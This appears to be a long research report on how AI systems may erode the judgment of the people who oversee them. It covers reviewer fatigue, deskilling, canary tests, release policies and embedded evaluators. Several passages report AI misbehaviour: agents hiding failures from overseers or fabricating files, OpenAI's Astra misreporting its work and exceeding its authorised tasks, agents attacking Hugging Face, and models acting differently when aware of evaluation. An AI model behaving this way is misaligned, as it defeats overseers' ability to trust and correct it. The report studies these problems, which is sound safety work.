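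Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model (also called a reward model) that Anthropic had trained to value helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts designed to tempt Claude into harmful replies, generated 32 replies to each and let the preference model choose. Stronger selection neither reduced the rate of harmful replies nor raised it substantially, so the preference model was less biased than users' ratings might suggest. Because the prompts were artificial, the result does not show how often harmful replies occur in ordinary use.

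Moderate and severe potential for harm became more common in the rated conversations over the year, with a sharp rise around June 2025. The increase took several months, which does not fit a sudden effect of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, released shortly before June. Sensitive topics became more common, but rates of potential harm also rose within those topics. More vulnerable people may have started to leave ratings, or users may have become more willing to confide in Claude. If Claude made fewer basic mistakes, users would also have reported fewer ordinary complaints, making other conversations a larger share of the sample. The data cannot separate these explanations.

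### Unaided skill after working with AI

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens to professionals whose skill can be tested, which ratings from chatbot users do not show. It studied four centres in Poland that introduced AI to help doctors find polyps, which are growths in the bowel. Doctors then used the AI in some examinations but not in others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done without AI in the three months after it.

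Before the AI was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma, a kind of polyp that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, the rate fell to 22.4% of 648 patients. If the AI caused this drop, doctors missed adenomas in about one in five of the patients in whom they would previously have found one.

The study was observational, so it could not rule out other causes. Patients in the second period may have had fewer adenomas, although the effect remained after statistical adjustment for differences such as age and sex. The centres also performed many more colonoscopies after the AI arrived, and busier doctors may have searched less carefully. A stronger test would randomly choose which centres get the AI first.

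The result concerns how well doctors worked without the AI. It does not show whether they became worse at noticing the AI's mistakes, which is the skill an overseer needs most. The two skills are probably related, since a doctor who no longer finds polyps unaided is unlikely to notice one the AI has missed.

### Whether tired overseers train worse systems

Mitchell and colleagues argue that people who supervise AI agents are especially exposed to such losses. A user has to pursue her own goal while judging each proposed step, keeping track of a long plan and anticipating problems. The agent produces plans, reasoning and reports faster than she can read them. To keep up, experienced programmers take shortcuts, such as trusting that an agent will follow its plan or that code is correct if it passes its tests.

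These shortcuts may harm more than one user's work. Mitchell and colleagues warn of a feedback loop: if developers train on hasty approvals, "the human rater can become the exploitable part of the reward channel". They add that an agent that can predict what its overseer won't inspect could hide its failures there. They cite research in which agents concealed failures by fabricating files or substituting sources, though that research does not show that the agents had learned a particular overseer's habits.

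Some evidence supports each link in this feedback loop. Anthropic's test of permission prompts suggests that people approve less carefully as a session goes on. In the GPT-4o update, a major developer trained on users' approval and released a more agreeable model, at least partly as a result. But the users who rated GPT-4o were not tired supervisors of an agent, and the testers in Anthropic's study did not train the agent's next version. Combining these findings into one loop is therefore an inference, and testing it would require a study that follows the same overseers and the same product through several rounds of training.

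Mitchell and colleagues propose that companies track whether an agent's output becomes more confident or easier to skim as its overseers show more signs of fatigue. They report no results from such a test. A correlation would be ambiguous, because long sessions may involve different tasks from short ones, and clear summaries can help a tired person notice an error.

One objection is that training on people's preferences will eventually make AI systems trustworthy enough to need little supervision. One reply is that this training depends on people's approvals, which fatigue makes unreliable, so developers would have to check the approvals against an independent measure of how well people are overseeing the system. This reply is strong where approvals are the main training signal, but weaker where a program can check the result.

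Developers can also replace human reviewers, who get tired, with AI models. Mitchell and colleagues think this shift makes human feedback even less reliable as a way to correct AI systems. Sharma and colleagues used Claude models to classify conversations with Claude, but a model that accepts a user's suspicions in conversation may also fail to flag them as a reviewer. More than 95% of the models' ratings were within one level of the human ratings, but on a four-level scale, a one-level error can still mean confusing a mild case with a moderate one. In September 2026, Anthropic likewise used its own models to rate how much of its AI research and development Claude leads. Anthropic disclosed this, but ratings by the models being assessed are not independent evidence of how much they can do.

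## Checking judgment away from the system

Clinicians who doubt a patient's verdict on a brain stimulator can change its setting and ask again. A company could similarly check the people who oversee an AI system by comparing their verdicts with ones the system has not influenced. Meier and D'Sa propose the check only for patients, so applying it to AI oversight is an inference. Two differences from the clinic affect how well it would work.

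### Trained approval and replaceable judges

Many AI developers train their systems on people's approval, but nobody trains a stimulator that way. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), which considers the use of AI agents for safety research, argues that training on human feedback makes the agents' work look correct to human judges, so the work is likely to contain errors that reviewers will not catch. Because this training shapes the output itself, the output can mislead someone who has never used the system before, whereas a stimulator's current affects only the patient who has the implant.

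The other difference helps AI developers. When Ruth, the fictional cancer patient, chooses between two operations, her surgeons need a preference only she can supply. An overseer's verdict is usually about something outside the overseer, such as whether code works or whether a repair cost matches the invoice. If a reviewer's judgment has shifted, the company can ask an unexposed evaluator, someone who has had no earlier contact with the system, without first returning the reviewer to her earlier state. For code, it can often run more tests as well.

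An evaluator who has not been exposed to the system cannot say what a particular user wants. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice asked an assistant to help her eat well and ended up happily eating fast food. Someone else could check whether the assistant told her the truth about nutrition and followed her original request, but only Alice can report what she wants now. If her answer has changed, the check does not settle which answer should count.

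Many verdicts depend on both a fact and a standard. Suppose the insurer's reviewer has started to send back reports because they list evidence against their own conclusions. An unexposed evaluator can check whether that evidence is accurate, but it is up to the insurer whether reports should include such a list, so the reviewer's changed taste need not settle the question. Paid chatbot raters are in a similar position when a developer wants to know what users in general like. New raters can replace influenced ones, but they can only say what people like on first contact.

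### A changed judge and a fooled judge

The insurer could give the same wrong reports to its regular reviewers and to comparable people who have never used the assistant. If the regular reviewers approve more of them, working with the assistant has probably changed how they judge. If both groups approve the same number, the regular reviewers are no worse than the others, but both groups may be approving most of them.

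The on/off check can therefore detect a change in a judge, but not an output that would mislead a new judge just as easily. Wen and colleagues' evaluators saw each question only once, yet they accepted more wrong answers from the trained model, often with high confidence. Replacing them with other new evaluators would not have exposed the problem.

To test whether outputs are becoming more misleading, a developer has to change the system while keeping the judges comparable. The developer could give wrong outputs from the old and new versions to similar groups of evaluators who haven't been exposed to the system, then compare how many each group accepts. Someone must first establish by other means that the outputs are wrong. The insurer needs both comparisons because an assistant can produce more convincing mistakes while its reviewers are becoming less careful.

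### How many judgments the check needs

Suppose, with invented numbers, that exposed evaluators falsely approve 40% of known-wrong items and unexposed evaluators approve 30%. Researchers often plan a study to have 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the expected size, with a test at the 5% significance level. If each group makes n independent judgments, the standard error of the difference between their approval rates is

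√[(0.40 × 0.60 + 0.30 × 0.70) / n] = √(0.45 / n)

In a two-sided test at the 5% level, the observed difference must exceed 1.96 standard errors. Random variation will sometimes push it below that line. To clear the line 80% of the time, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors higher, or 2.80 in total. Setting 0.10 equal to 2.80 × √(0.45 / n) gives

n = 2.80² × 0.45 / 0.10² ≈ 353

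Each group therefore has to make roughly 350 judgments. If the difference were only five percentage points, 35% against 30%, each group would need about 1,370. One reviewer who received one known-wrong report every working day would take more than a year to make 350 judgments.

Judgments by the same person are correlated, because someone who is lenient about one report is likely to be lenient about others. If each person makes m judgments with correlation ρ, the study needs 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as many judgments as it would if they were all independent. With 35 judgments per person and a correlation of 0.05, that factor is 2.7, so each group needs about 950 judgments from 27 or 28 people. Ten people per group would be too few however many reports they read, because at that correlation their judgments would always carry less information than 200 independent ones.

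The items should also include correct ones. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes the monitoring of AI systems as a signal detection task, in which overseers look for cues that something is wrong. Signal detection theory distinguishes between a person's sensitivity, which is how well they can tell good outputs from bad ones, and their criterion, which is how much evidence they need before they object. Suppose the unexposed evaluators in the example approve 80% of correct items. If the exposed evaluators approve about 87% of them, then under the standard model both groups are equally sensitive and the exposed group is more willing to approve. If the exposed group also approves 80%, it has become worse at telling good outputs from bad ones. Clearer instructions might make a lenient reviewer stricter, but a reviewer who no longer recognises errors needs to practise or be replaced.

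A test with only wrong items would also reward people for rejecting everything. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) examined 4,551 judgments by language models checking compliance tasks. Elaborate records of how the work had been done led some of the models to confidently reject correct work, but did not make the models miss more errors. People may react differently, but a company that tested only for missed errors would not find out whether they also rejected correct work.

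### Finding items with known answers

*Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) proposes a way to make test items. Testers establish the answer independently, keep a verified version and introduce one known error into a copy. They then compare responses to a neutral request with responses to an explicit request to audit the work. With a human reviewer, this comparison could separate attention from ability. If she finds the error only when asked to look for one, she still has the skill but is not using it in her daily work. The paper develops its method on an organic chemistry case and says that direct use in patient care would need validation with clinical cases.

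Mitchell and colleagues suggest hiding known errors, which they call canaries, in an AI agent's ordinary output. A reviewer who misses one might get a break, a different task or more training. They argue that this safeguard keeps working as the reviewer's judgment degrades because it does not depend on that judgment. This is true of the scoring, since somebody else already knows the answer. But how well the score predicts the reviewer's handling of real errors depends on how closely the planted ones resemble them.

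This resemblance may be hard to achieve. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* predicts that AI agents will make errors unlike human ones, which reviewers may struggle to identify. The insurer's reviewer might catch every misplaced decimal that a colleague planted and still miss the assistant's plausible account of damage that never happened. The assistant's own past mistakes would make better test items. The insurer could collect some of them when final repair bills arrive, but would miss any that nobody discovers.

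*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) discusses canaries that test AI systems for cheating, and its warnings also apply to tests of people. It treats a triggered canary as an alarm, not proof, because an ambiguous item or an unrelated bug can produce the same result. Similarly, a reviewer who misses one planted error may have found the item ambiguous, so one miss is a poor reason to remove her. Canaries can also miss cheating, because a system that cheats selectively may avoid them. The paper recommends measuring how many failures the canaries detect and how often they raise false alarms.

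Known-answer items have already exposed weak oversight. In Anthropic's test of a coding agent, most paid testers failed to refuse a planted dangerous command. Mitchell and colleagues do not test whether regularly planting errors makes reviewers more careful. They acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is workplace surveillance, and that people may start to work towards whatever it measures. A reviewer whose bonus depended on catching planted errors would learn to look for the kind her employer usually plants.

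A trusted set of answers could also help a developer check its training data. Wu's statistical tests detected when as few as 10% of ratings had been randomly reversed, a change that barely affected the usual accuracy measure. But the tests required either several trained reward models or a reference known to be clean, and developers normally have neither.

### Waiting for the influence to fade

The washout period for a brain stimulator is at most a few hours, but an AI system's influence can remain in what people remember and do. A reviewer who stops using the assistant still remembers its arguments and may keep reading only the summary. Users in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment kept following accounts that X's algorithm had led them to. People can also remember choices they never made. Wu cites research in which people's choices between faces were secretly swapped, and the swaps carried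 over into their later choices.

Lost skill may not return with time away from the system, because it can take practice to recover. A reviewer who spends a month on holiday avoids the assistant, but she doesn't assess any claims either. A fairer test would have her work unaided and judge items with known answers after a day, a week and a month, with new items each time because she might remember the old ones. If she approved fewer wrong items each time without rejecting more correct ones, it would seem that the influence was fading or her skill was returning.

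The nearest real test of this kind with professionals comes from medicine. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used AI to find polyps. The table shows how often they found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

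| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors found significantly more polyps with AI. After the clinics removed the AI, neither group differed significantly from its starting level. The researchers' statistical model did not treat examinations by the same doctor as independent.

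The Norwegian and Polish results could both be consistent with a modest loss of skill, although they seem to contradict each other. In the Polish study, doctors found fewer adenomas without AI after their clinics had introduced it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, gives a range of 11% to 47% lower odds for that study. The Norwegian result for experienced doctors is compatible with anything from 24% lower odds of finding a polyp to 12% higher odds, so the two ranges overlap. At 24% lower odds, these doctors' detection rate would have fallen from 28.3% to about 23%.

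The Norwegian study also had no group that never used AI, so other changes over time could have hidden a loss of skill. Three of the inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The study is still useful evidence that professionals do not inevitably get much worse after working with AI, at least at a task they still perform themselves, but a reviewer who only approves finished reports gets less practice.

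Contact with AI may improve a person's judgment. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (2025), Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues studied six doctors and concluded that training with AI improved the quality of their later colonoscopies. So if exposed and unexposed evaluators disagree, the exposed group may be right, and the company needs cases with known answers to tell which group is.

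### When nobody is unexposed

Unexposed evaluators may become hard to find. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had this problem when measuring how much AI speeds up experienced programmers. It recruited 57 developers and randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task they submitted. Between 30% and 50% of them said they had withheld some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. Other developers refused to take part, and one participant completed none of the tasks on which AI was forbidden.

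METR attributes the reluctance mainly to developers' higher expectations of AI, though it had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably contributed. It considers the data an unreliable guide to how much AI now speeds up programmers. The experiment did not measure oversight, but a company that wanted an agent's code reviewed by people who hadn't been exposed to the agent would have to recruit from a similar population. Programmers who still choose to work without AI may be unusually skilled at it. If they caught more errors than the company's regular reviewers, the difference could have existed before anyone used the agent.

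Defining an unexposed evaluator as someone who has had no contact with the product is less reassuring when the product is new. Nobody has used it yet, but many people will have used similar systems that write in the same confident style and make the same kinds of mistake, so they may already have learned to trust it.

The insurer could avoid some of these problems by planning before it introduces the assistant. It could have every reviewer judge a set of reports with known answers and keep the results as a baseline. It could then introduce the assistant in randomly chosen offices first and retest reviewers in every office a few months later. The results from offices still without the assistant would show how much judgment had changed for other reasons.

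Randomly assigning reports to be assisted or unassisted would give a less clear result. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) explains why, using a model of judges who receive an algorithm's recommendations in some of their cases. It proposes, based on earlier research rather than a measured result, that a judge responds more to the algorithm when a larger share of her cases comes with a recommendation. The effect measured in an experiment would then depend on its mix of assisted and unassisted cases. Randomly assigning whole people or offices avoids this problem but needs more participants to reach the same statistical power. METR notes that it would also lose power if it randomised developers instead of tasks.

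If the assistant is already in use everywhere, the insurer can still measure false approvals with known-answer items. It would learn how many wrong reports its reviewers accept today, but not whether they would have rejected the same reports a year ago.

### Hiding the source and judging first

In blind rating, evaluators do not know which system or version produced an output, which removes the effect of the system's reputation. Reputation can affect judgment even when the content stays the same. In Glickman and Sharot's experiment with faces, people drifted towards other people's answers when they believed the answers came from an AI.

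Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) say in *Confirmation bias* that, ideally, a judge would also not know which answer the AI prefers. They tested what happens when judges do know. In their first study, 192 people answered difficult questions with help from a version of GPT-4 that was right 75% of the time. Some first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This improved their accuracy on questions the model had got wrong but gave no overall advantage. In a second study, people researched the model's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. Telling judges to check an answer themselves may therefore do little good once they have seen it.

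Blinding cannot protect an evaluator from a misleading argument in the output. Wen and colleagues' evaluators rated blind, and the trained model still misled them more often. Blinding is also hard to maintain with regular reviewers, who may recognise the assistant's style after reading hundreds of its reports.

A company can instead ask reviewers to record their own judgment before they see the AI's. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites evidence that such measures make people less likely to accept an AI's recommendation automatically, and work more reliably than explanations of the recommendation. That evidence comes from tasks with a single decision. In a study of 373 people who made decisions about the risk of violence in psychiatry, three measures of this kind failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations. They did especially little for people who do not enjoy effortful thinking.

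Judging first also takes time and is impractical for every step of an agent's long plan. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI system's grades for 82 student answers. Participants often checked every answer individually, which they found ineffective and frustrating. The insurer could instead have its reviewers assess a random sample of claims from scratch. Answering first did not stop Glickman and Sharot's participants from drifting, but reviewers' first answers would at least give the insurer a record to check for drift.

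### Rotating reviewers

Rotation limits how long any one person works with a system. The best evidence for it comes from factory inspections. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Toffel, 2015) summarises an analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits, in which auditors reported fewer violations at factories they had audited before. An auditor who returns to a factory knows its managers and may find it awkward to report them. A reviewer has no such relationship with software, so familiarity may affect her less, or differently.

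The same analysis found that less experienced and less trained audit teams also reported fewer violations, so an insurer that kept replacing its reviewers with beginners might miss more errors through their inexperience than it caught by bringing in new people. It would do better to exchange experienced reviewers between departments that use different systems. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest moving people between assisted and unassisted versions of the same task, which would give them practice at assessing claims themselves.

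How often reviewers should move depends on how quickly their judgment drifts. Glickman and Sharot found a shift within 300 trials, and a busy reviewer could make that many judgments in a few weeks. But those trials were quick judgments of faces, and nobody has measured how long drift takes in people who review AI systems professionally.

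## Rules fixed in advance, outside reviewers and consent

Rotation and retesting begin only after people have started working with a system. A patient with a brain stimulator can act earlier by writing an advance directive before stimulation can affect her judgment. An AI developer does something similar when it writes release criteria before a model exists, because nobody has yet worked with the model or promised it to customers. This comparison is an inference.

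### Two companies and their release rules

Anthropic published rules of this kind in September 2023 as its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out capability levels and the safeguards each would require. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the promise to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures fell behind.

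Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February without that promise. Anthropic still says it will delay a highly capable model, meaning one that could compress two years of AI progress into one, if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. This holds only while Anthropic believes it has a significant lead. It also says it will delay if all competitors with such models can make a strong case that they have contained catastrophic risk and Anthropic cannot yet match their protection. Neither promise applies when Anthropic has close competitors that cannot make that case.

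Announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) says it often could not tell from its tests whether a model had passed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those results did not show that the risk was high either. More powerful models were available before longer laboratory studies ended. The company also cites slow government action and safeguards that one company may not be able to provide alone. It adds in the policy that if only careful developers paused, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

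Some of this was unknown in 2023, which is a good reason to let a later judge revise the rule. But the pressure from rivals was foreseeable, and a pledge to pause matters most when there is strong pressure not to pause. The newsletter writer Mowshowitz says in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments. Anthropic says it rewrote the policy before reaching the levels that would have triggered the hardest requirements, so nobody knows whether it would have paused.

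In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in some internal tests the model did not accurately disclose what it had done, and that it tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope and on how it reported its work. Astra also did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, according to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, which adds that the original report did not name them. OpenAI had released its GPT-4o update in 2025 because users liked it, although some expert testers had doubts, but with Astra it gave its own tests more weight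 than the launch.

OpenAI withheld a single product, whereas Anthropic's old pledge could have halted the training of all its stronger models. OpenAI also may not have been following a rule, since neither news report says whether it had written down a pass mark before it tested Astra, or who could have waived it. If staff set one after they saw the results, the decision showed sound judgment by people who already knew the model, but it would not commit them to the same standard next time.

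### Who may rewrite the rule

A patient's advance directive takes effect when someone else finds that she has lost the capacity to decide. Nobody makes that finding about a company, so it can replace its earlier decision whenever it wants, just as a patient who still has capacity can.

Under version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, propose changes. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate governance body. The company may publish a new version on the day it takes effect, so outsiders may have no time to object. Anthropic lists three more versions by 26 May 2026, making four in about three months. Frequent revision does not prove that the company loosened the policy, but a rule that changes every few weeks gives little protection against short-term pressures.

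Anthropic names pressures from rivals and politics, and there is no evidence that its models swayed the people who rewrote the policy. But Anthropic expects that risk to grow, and warns in the policy that AI systems may come to do much of the research behind risk assessments while also being able to manipulate the evidence. A board that relaxed a rule because of such evidence would be relying on the systems the rule is supposed to restrain.

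A strict rule also has a price. Suppose that a later judge wants to override it. With probability s, the system or the business has swayed the judge, and overriding the rule would cause harm H. Otherwise the rule is out of date, and obeying it causes a delay with cost D. Binding the judge is better on average when

s × H > (1 − s) × D

If the harm is 20 times the loss from the delay (D), binding is better whenever s is above 1/21, or about 5%. If the harm is only twice the loss, s must exceed one third. Anthropic in effect argues that D is larger than it looks, because a lone pause gives influence to less careful developers. Nobody knows the real values, and a judge swayed by the system would probably underestimate s.

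*Brainjacking in deep brain stimulation and autonomy* (Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues, 2018) describes how patients with brain stimulators can change their own settings, but only within limits that a clinician has set. A developer could adopt a similar compromise by letting its staff tighten a release rule at once but requiring an outside body to approve any loosening after a waiting period. The rule could then still change in response to new evidence. The outside body would need to be independent of the developer and have enough access to judge that evidence.

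### Evaluators inside the companies

Until recently, outside evaluators often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests at that stage could not have caught the incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the developer platform Hugging Face, because the incident arose much earlier in development. Apollo markets itself as an evaluator and so has an interest in this conclusion, but the timing of the incident supports the argument.

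In October 2026, Anthropic gave six people from METR company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that they cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic compares the arrangement to regulators placing inspectors in the largest banks, but this overstates METR's independence because banks do not choose their inspectors.

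OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements with four organisations, which it names in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table draws on announcements by the evaluators Apollo Research (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026) and Transluce (*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*), ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, and the CNA report.

| Evaluator | Developer | What it examines | Terms |
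|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and practices | Employee-like access; publishes without approval, subject to redactions |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | The chemical and biological chapter of a risk report | Needs approval to publish |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against their developers | Six people for four months, with scoped access |
| METR | OpenAI | Alignment and monitoring | Focuses on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
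| Transluce | OpenAI | OpenAI's own alignment evaluations | Six weeks on site |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Models during training runs | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will publish findings |

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who objects that the evaluators have narrow scopes and cannot read the company's internal chat. OpenAI replies that no standards for such work exist yet and that evaluators can ask to speak to employees it has not approved in advance.

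Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, also bar it from publishing what employees tell it in those conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can still say so. The restriction matters because employees are well placed to notice that their colleagues have stopped reading what a model writes, and the company's logs may not show it.

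Outside audits are also part of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026. It calls for internal controls, an internal team to check them, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. Mondaq's *Trump’s AI Accord* points out that the accord is voluntary, carries no penalties and does not specify what auditors must test. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed in December to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to aim to hold the board committee's first meeting by 31 January 2027. An Illinois law provides for audits from 2028, so the requirement there will not be voluntary.

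### How independent the reviewers are

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the AI auditors. She has a stake in the question because her firm sells AI audits. Anthropic's policy bars reviewers who have a financial interest in the company or close personal relationships with its staff. It also advises against teams whose revenue and success depend "entirely" on Anthropic and similar companies. A firm that earned half its income from AI developers might meet that standard, but its reviewers might still worry about losing contracts.

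The risk of a biased review is greater when the developer chooses the reviewer, pays it and decides whether to invite it back. A regulator or a common fund could take over those decisions without changing who does the technical work. A fee alone does not have to bias a review, since accountants and doctors take fees too.

Close access may also weaken evaluators' independence. Embedded evaluators spend months among the company's staff and read its models' output, so their judgment is gradually exposed to both. Factory auditors reported fewer violations at sites they had audited before, and the same could happen with embedded evaluators, though nobody has measured it. OpenAI's protocols include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, and Apollo's pilot ends after four months. A developer could go further by having a second team that has never worked on site judge a sample of the evidence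 the embedded team collects.

Models may also respond to their reviewers. Apollo Research reports that, in its earlier work with OpenAI, models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affected their behaviour. The same collaboration found that models can increasingly favour a grader's preferences over a user's instructions as reinforcement learning progresses. If an outside reviewer grades a model's answers, the model may have learned to please that reviewer too.

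Reviewers who use the developer's own model to read its logs lose independence in another way. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two reviewers each miss 20% of serious faults. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.20 × 0.20 = 4% of the faults. If both rely on the same model and their misses have a correlation of 0.5, they both miss

0.20² + 0.5 × 0.20 × 0.80 = 12%

of the faults, three times as many. Using a different company's model should help if it makes different mistakes, but models from different companies may share training data and habits. Items with known answers would show whether both reviewers miss the same faults.

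### Agreeing to use a system and agreeing to be changed

Clinicians ask patients to consent to stimulation before it can affect their judgment. A person who starts using an AI system usually agrees to a service, such as drafting reports, and nobody asks whether she also consents to the system changing what she wants.

*Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) provides terms for what such an agreement would cover. A meta-preference is a preference about one's own preferences, as when somebody has a racist instinct and wishes he did not. A preference-change preference is about how a preference forms. For example, the insurer's reviewer might be happy to come to prefer shorter reports because experience taught her that longer ones were padded, but she might object if she came to prefer them only because they were quicker to clear.

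Franklin and colleagues use this distinction to separate permissible change from manipulation. They draw on an account in which influence is manipulative if it does not engage a person's capacity for reflective choice, so learning is acceptable but induced addiction is not. They deny that the preferences a person would have after calm, informed reflection can settle which changes are permissible, because trusting calm reflection over emotion is itself a meta-preference. A system could presumably change meta-preferences too. For example, a reviewer who has come to like short reports may also have stopped caring how that happened.

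Philosophers disagree about whether that history matters. On the internalist accounts Pugh and colleagues describe, a desire is a person's own if it survives her scrutiny. Externalists add that its causal history must meet certain conditions. The externalist approach is more practical for overseers because an investigator can examine training data and records of use instead of asking the influenced person to vouch for herself.

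Consent also covers only what a person agreed to. Pugh and colleagues imagine Alex, who agrees to brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease before a hacker takes control of his device. Alex consented to the treatment but not to the hacker's settings. Retraining raises a milder version of the same problem. A user who accepted a chatbot's terms of service in January may be talking to a model with quite different effects in April, under the same terms.

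Even a careful description beforehand may not be enough. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, draws on the philosopher L. A. Paul's point that some experiences change people's values, so people cannot fully evaluate those experiences in advance. Ji also adapts Edna Ullmann-Margalit's distinction between opting for a new life, which a person confronts as her own decision, and drifting into one through inertia. The reviewer drifted, since nobody asked her during the year whether she wanted to become a different kind of reviewer. Ji adds that people may be content with a life they drifted into, so the lack of consent does not show that the reviewer's new standard is worse.

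A developer or employer who can foresee a particular change in the people overseeing an AI system, such as a loss of skill, can describe it when asking for their consent, and ask again once they have some experience of the system. It would be unreasonable to require consent for every small effect, since every job and friendship changes people and nobody signs a form for each change.

Consent has a more basic weakness in oversight, because the reviewer's choice also affects people who never agreed to it. A patient who consents to stimulation lives with most of the consequences herself. But if the reviewer agrees to work in a way that makes her less careful, some of the consequences fall on policyholders. Her consent can make the change fair to her, but it doesn't make her approvals more reliable.

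### What European law covers

The European Union's AI Act has provisions on manipulation and oversight. Article 5, which has applied since 2 February 2025, bans systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The ban applies only if the distortion leads people to a decision they would not otherwise have made and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

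Franklin, Moreira Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, criticised the European Parliament's draft of this article for covering behaviour but not preferences. A system could change what people want long before the change affects what they do. They proposed an explicit ban on manipulating preferences, but the enacted article still refers to behaviour. The enacted article could apply to an assistant that deceived a reviewer into signing a harmful report, but it would be much harder to apply to one whose ordinary, useful drafts slowly changed her standards, because no single technique was manipulative.

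The draft also exempted approved therapeutic uses of subliminal techniques if the people exposed to them gave specific informed consent. This comes close to requiring consent to the influence as well as to the service. Franklin and colleagues warned that the exemption was risky because the European Medicines Agency did not regulate digital therapeutics. They would also count a decision as informed only if the person understood the AI's influence on it. That standard is demanding because participants in experiments seldom recognised such influence.

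Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that overseers can understand the systems' limits, override them, stop them and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. These duties do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review (July 2026), an amending law moved their start to 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. The insurer's assistant would probably fall outside Article 14 even then, because the Act's list of high-risk insurance uses covers life and health insurance, not storm damage.

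Awareness of a system's influence is a weak remedy on its own. In the one experiment that tested warnings, they did not reduce the influence of biased writing assistants. The power to override or stop a system is a stronger remedy, but an overseer will use it only if she notices that something is wrong.

### Qualifying an overseer

The closest counterpart to a capacity assessment is a list of four requirements for overseers by Sterz and colleagues, which Faas and colleagues summarise. An effective overseer needs causal power (the means to intervene), epistemic access (enough knowledge to recognise a risk), self-control (which fatigue or alcohol can take away) and fitting intentions (the motivation to do the job properly).

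The standard for qualifying an overseer can be stricter than the one for assessing a patient's capacity. A patient has a right to make decisions about her own life, but nobody has a comparable right to approve an insurer's reports, so the insurer can ask reviewers to demonstrate their skill first. Where verdicts have right answers, the insurer can also test whether reviewers reach them, which would catch some changes in judgment that a capacity assessment misses.

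The qualification should be specific to a task and a system, and it should lapse when the developer makes a major update. The AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, though this duty has also been postponed.

A certificate is weak evidence of self-control, which can vary within a day. It also doesn't guarantee that a qualified person will look in the right place. In the grading workshops that Faas and colleagues ran, one of the approaches participants found more positive was to concentrate on tests that were easy and enjoyable to grade, which may not be the ones with errors. Participants also wanted to know exactly what they were responsible for and to exchange views with other overseers, both of which depend on how the employer organises the work.

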